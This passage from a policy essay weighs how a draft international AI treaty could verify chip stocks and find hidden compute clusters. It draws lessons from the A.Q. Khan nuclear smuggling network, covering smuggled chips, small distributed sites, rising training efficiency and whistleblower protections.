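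The draft could also expose informants. It would require the technical body to give the United States and China everything it received, without filtering. If an American agency reported a hidden Chinese site, the report would go to Beijing, along with any detail that might identify the source. An agency with someone like Urs Tinner inside a supplier would therefore have good reason to withhold its report. Scher and colleagues mention the usual rule that intelligence services don't pass on shared information without permission from the service that supplied it. The draft also promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it does not explain how either protection would work with unfiltered sharing.

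The accusing state could protect its source by submitting only an address. But the council is supposed to act on "credible information", and an address alone might not persuade the country that has to vote for an inspection of its own territory.

### States that make their own chips

Libya's order passed through companies in thirteen countries, so foreign intelligence services could recruit the people who ran the trade, and customs officers could stop goods on the way. A state that makes and installs its chips at home gives outsiders neither opportunity, and anyone who might inform on it lives under the authority of its police.

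China is the obvious case, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has an emerging supply chain of its own. They still think monitoring chip production is feasible because the factories are large and complex. Kemp argued that a state could make basic centrifuges in ordinary workshops, but nobody can make advanced chips that way. Other governments probably know where the main plants are, so a state could hide some of its chips more easily than a factory.

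It would not need to hide many chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips a quarter in 2025. If someone diverted 1 percent of one quarter's chips, and each did only half the work of an H100, they would equal 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft's banned level in about 12 days.

Inspectors inside the factory would therefore have to count almost perfectly. The rule on broken chips would help, because a manufacturer could not explain a shortfall by claiming that the missing chips had failed. Monitoring memory and packaging would also give inspectors totals to compare with the number of finished chips. All of this depends on the host country's permission, whereas Khan's pursuers did not need Libya's permission to put an informant in Malaysia.

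The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Member countries could normally sell chips to one another, but selling the equipment would need the council's unanimous approval. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up its factories and then withdraw. Chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer.

### Chips already sold

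An agreement that tracked only new chips would resemble an operation that began watching Khan in 2003, after Iran had its centrifuges and Libya had its bomb drawings. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They reject the argument that new production will soon make these chips unimportant, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total.

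An agreement might make old chips more valuable. Chips lose value quickly today because competitors keep buying more powerful ones. If a treaty stopped everyone from training larger models, a hidden H100 would stay useful until it broke, and few chips break each year.

Under the draft, authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The remaining clusters above the limit would take up to two years. Governments could speed up the search by buying chips, offering cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to a monitored site, and paying for broken ones.

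The two-year deadline may be realistic for chips whose owners declare them honestly, but it is optimistic for smuggled ones. Libya had a small programme and wanted foreign governments to believe it, yet the IAEA took almost five years to check its declaration. Chip investigators would have better records, because the manufacturers number their products and the main sellers are large companies, but they would be checking governments that did not want to be caught.

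### Small sites and rented chips

Scher and Thiergart expect that training a large model will stop requiring a state to put all its chips in one place, which would mean inspectors could no longer concentrate on the biggest sites. In their example, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each do the work of a single site with 100,000. Even if the split raised the cost by 30 percent, a determined government could afford it. They also note that the reactors on American naval vessels produce far more power than one of these smaller sites would need.

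The draft treaty faces the same problem at a smaller scale. It would leave sets of 16 H100s unmonitored, and 63 such sets contain about 1,000 chips. It would forbid owners from linking these sets and ban research on training across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can leave each group of, for example, 128 chips. A group could still answer users' questions in text, but its connection would be too slow for a large training run with other groups. The limit might also block harmless data-heavy uses, such as video.

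Better training methods are a harder problem, and the nuclear analogy fails here. Physics fixes the separative work needed to make a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate that both MIRI papers use. After two years at that rate, two chips could do roughly the training that took 16 before, so inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, which are the hardest to find.

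To address this, the draft restricts research that makes training more efficient and lets the technical body lower its limits. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might work on other approaches to AI unnoticed, so chip tracking would depend on research restrictions that it cannot enforce.

Cloud computing is less of a problem for an agreement than for export controls. A foreign customer can avoid an export rule that covers only hardware by renting chips, but under the draft those chips would still be in a monitored data centre, whoever rented them. Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating chips in fewer places and giving users remote access. This works only if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing, and engineers have yet to finish the technical layers needed for that.

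### Whether people would come forward

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign governments at every cluster size. The draft would offer them asylum, help them and their families leave safely, and cancel any contract requiring their silence. It would not pay them. Scher and colleagues say payments could add an incentive but might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

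The Khan case gives some reason to doubt that insiders would report a secret AI project. The Tinners told no government when they first realised whom they were helping, and Johan Meyer kept Libya's equipment in his factory until the police found it. Scher and colleagues think people on a secret AI project would be more likely to report it, because some may fear what they are building. A state could screen out such people, but large data centres also need electricians, cooling engineers and suppliers.

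These workers could have an advantage over SCOPE's machinists, who could not tell from the parts what they were making. A technician knows he is working in a data centre. If the technical body confirmed on request whether an address was on the register, he could find out whether the site was legal. Governments might object, because the answers would reveal where sensitive facilities are.

### How many failures an agreement could survive

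Khan's pursuers had time to make mistakes, because Libya received its first complete centrifuges in 1997 and still had no working cascade in 2003. Under the draft's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 12 days. That run alone might produce nothing dangerous, since Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a safety margin. As a last resort, if sanctions and diplomacy failed or there was no time for them, member states could seize chips, sabotage a project or attack it, but only if they found the project before it finished.

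The nuclear treaty system has survived failures, including North Korea's weapons. Scher and colleagues think an AI agreement could not survive even one, because they regard a superintelligence built outside it as comparable to a full-scale nuclear war. If they are right, a method that let most of Khan's deliveries through is far from sufficient, even with better records and faster inspections. Baker and colleagues aim only to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A state might hide one such project, but it would have to keep the chips, the electricity supply and the staff secret for much longer than 12 days.
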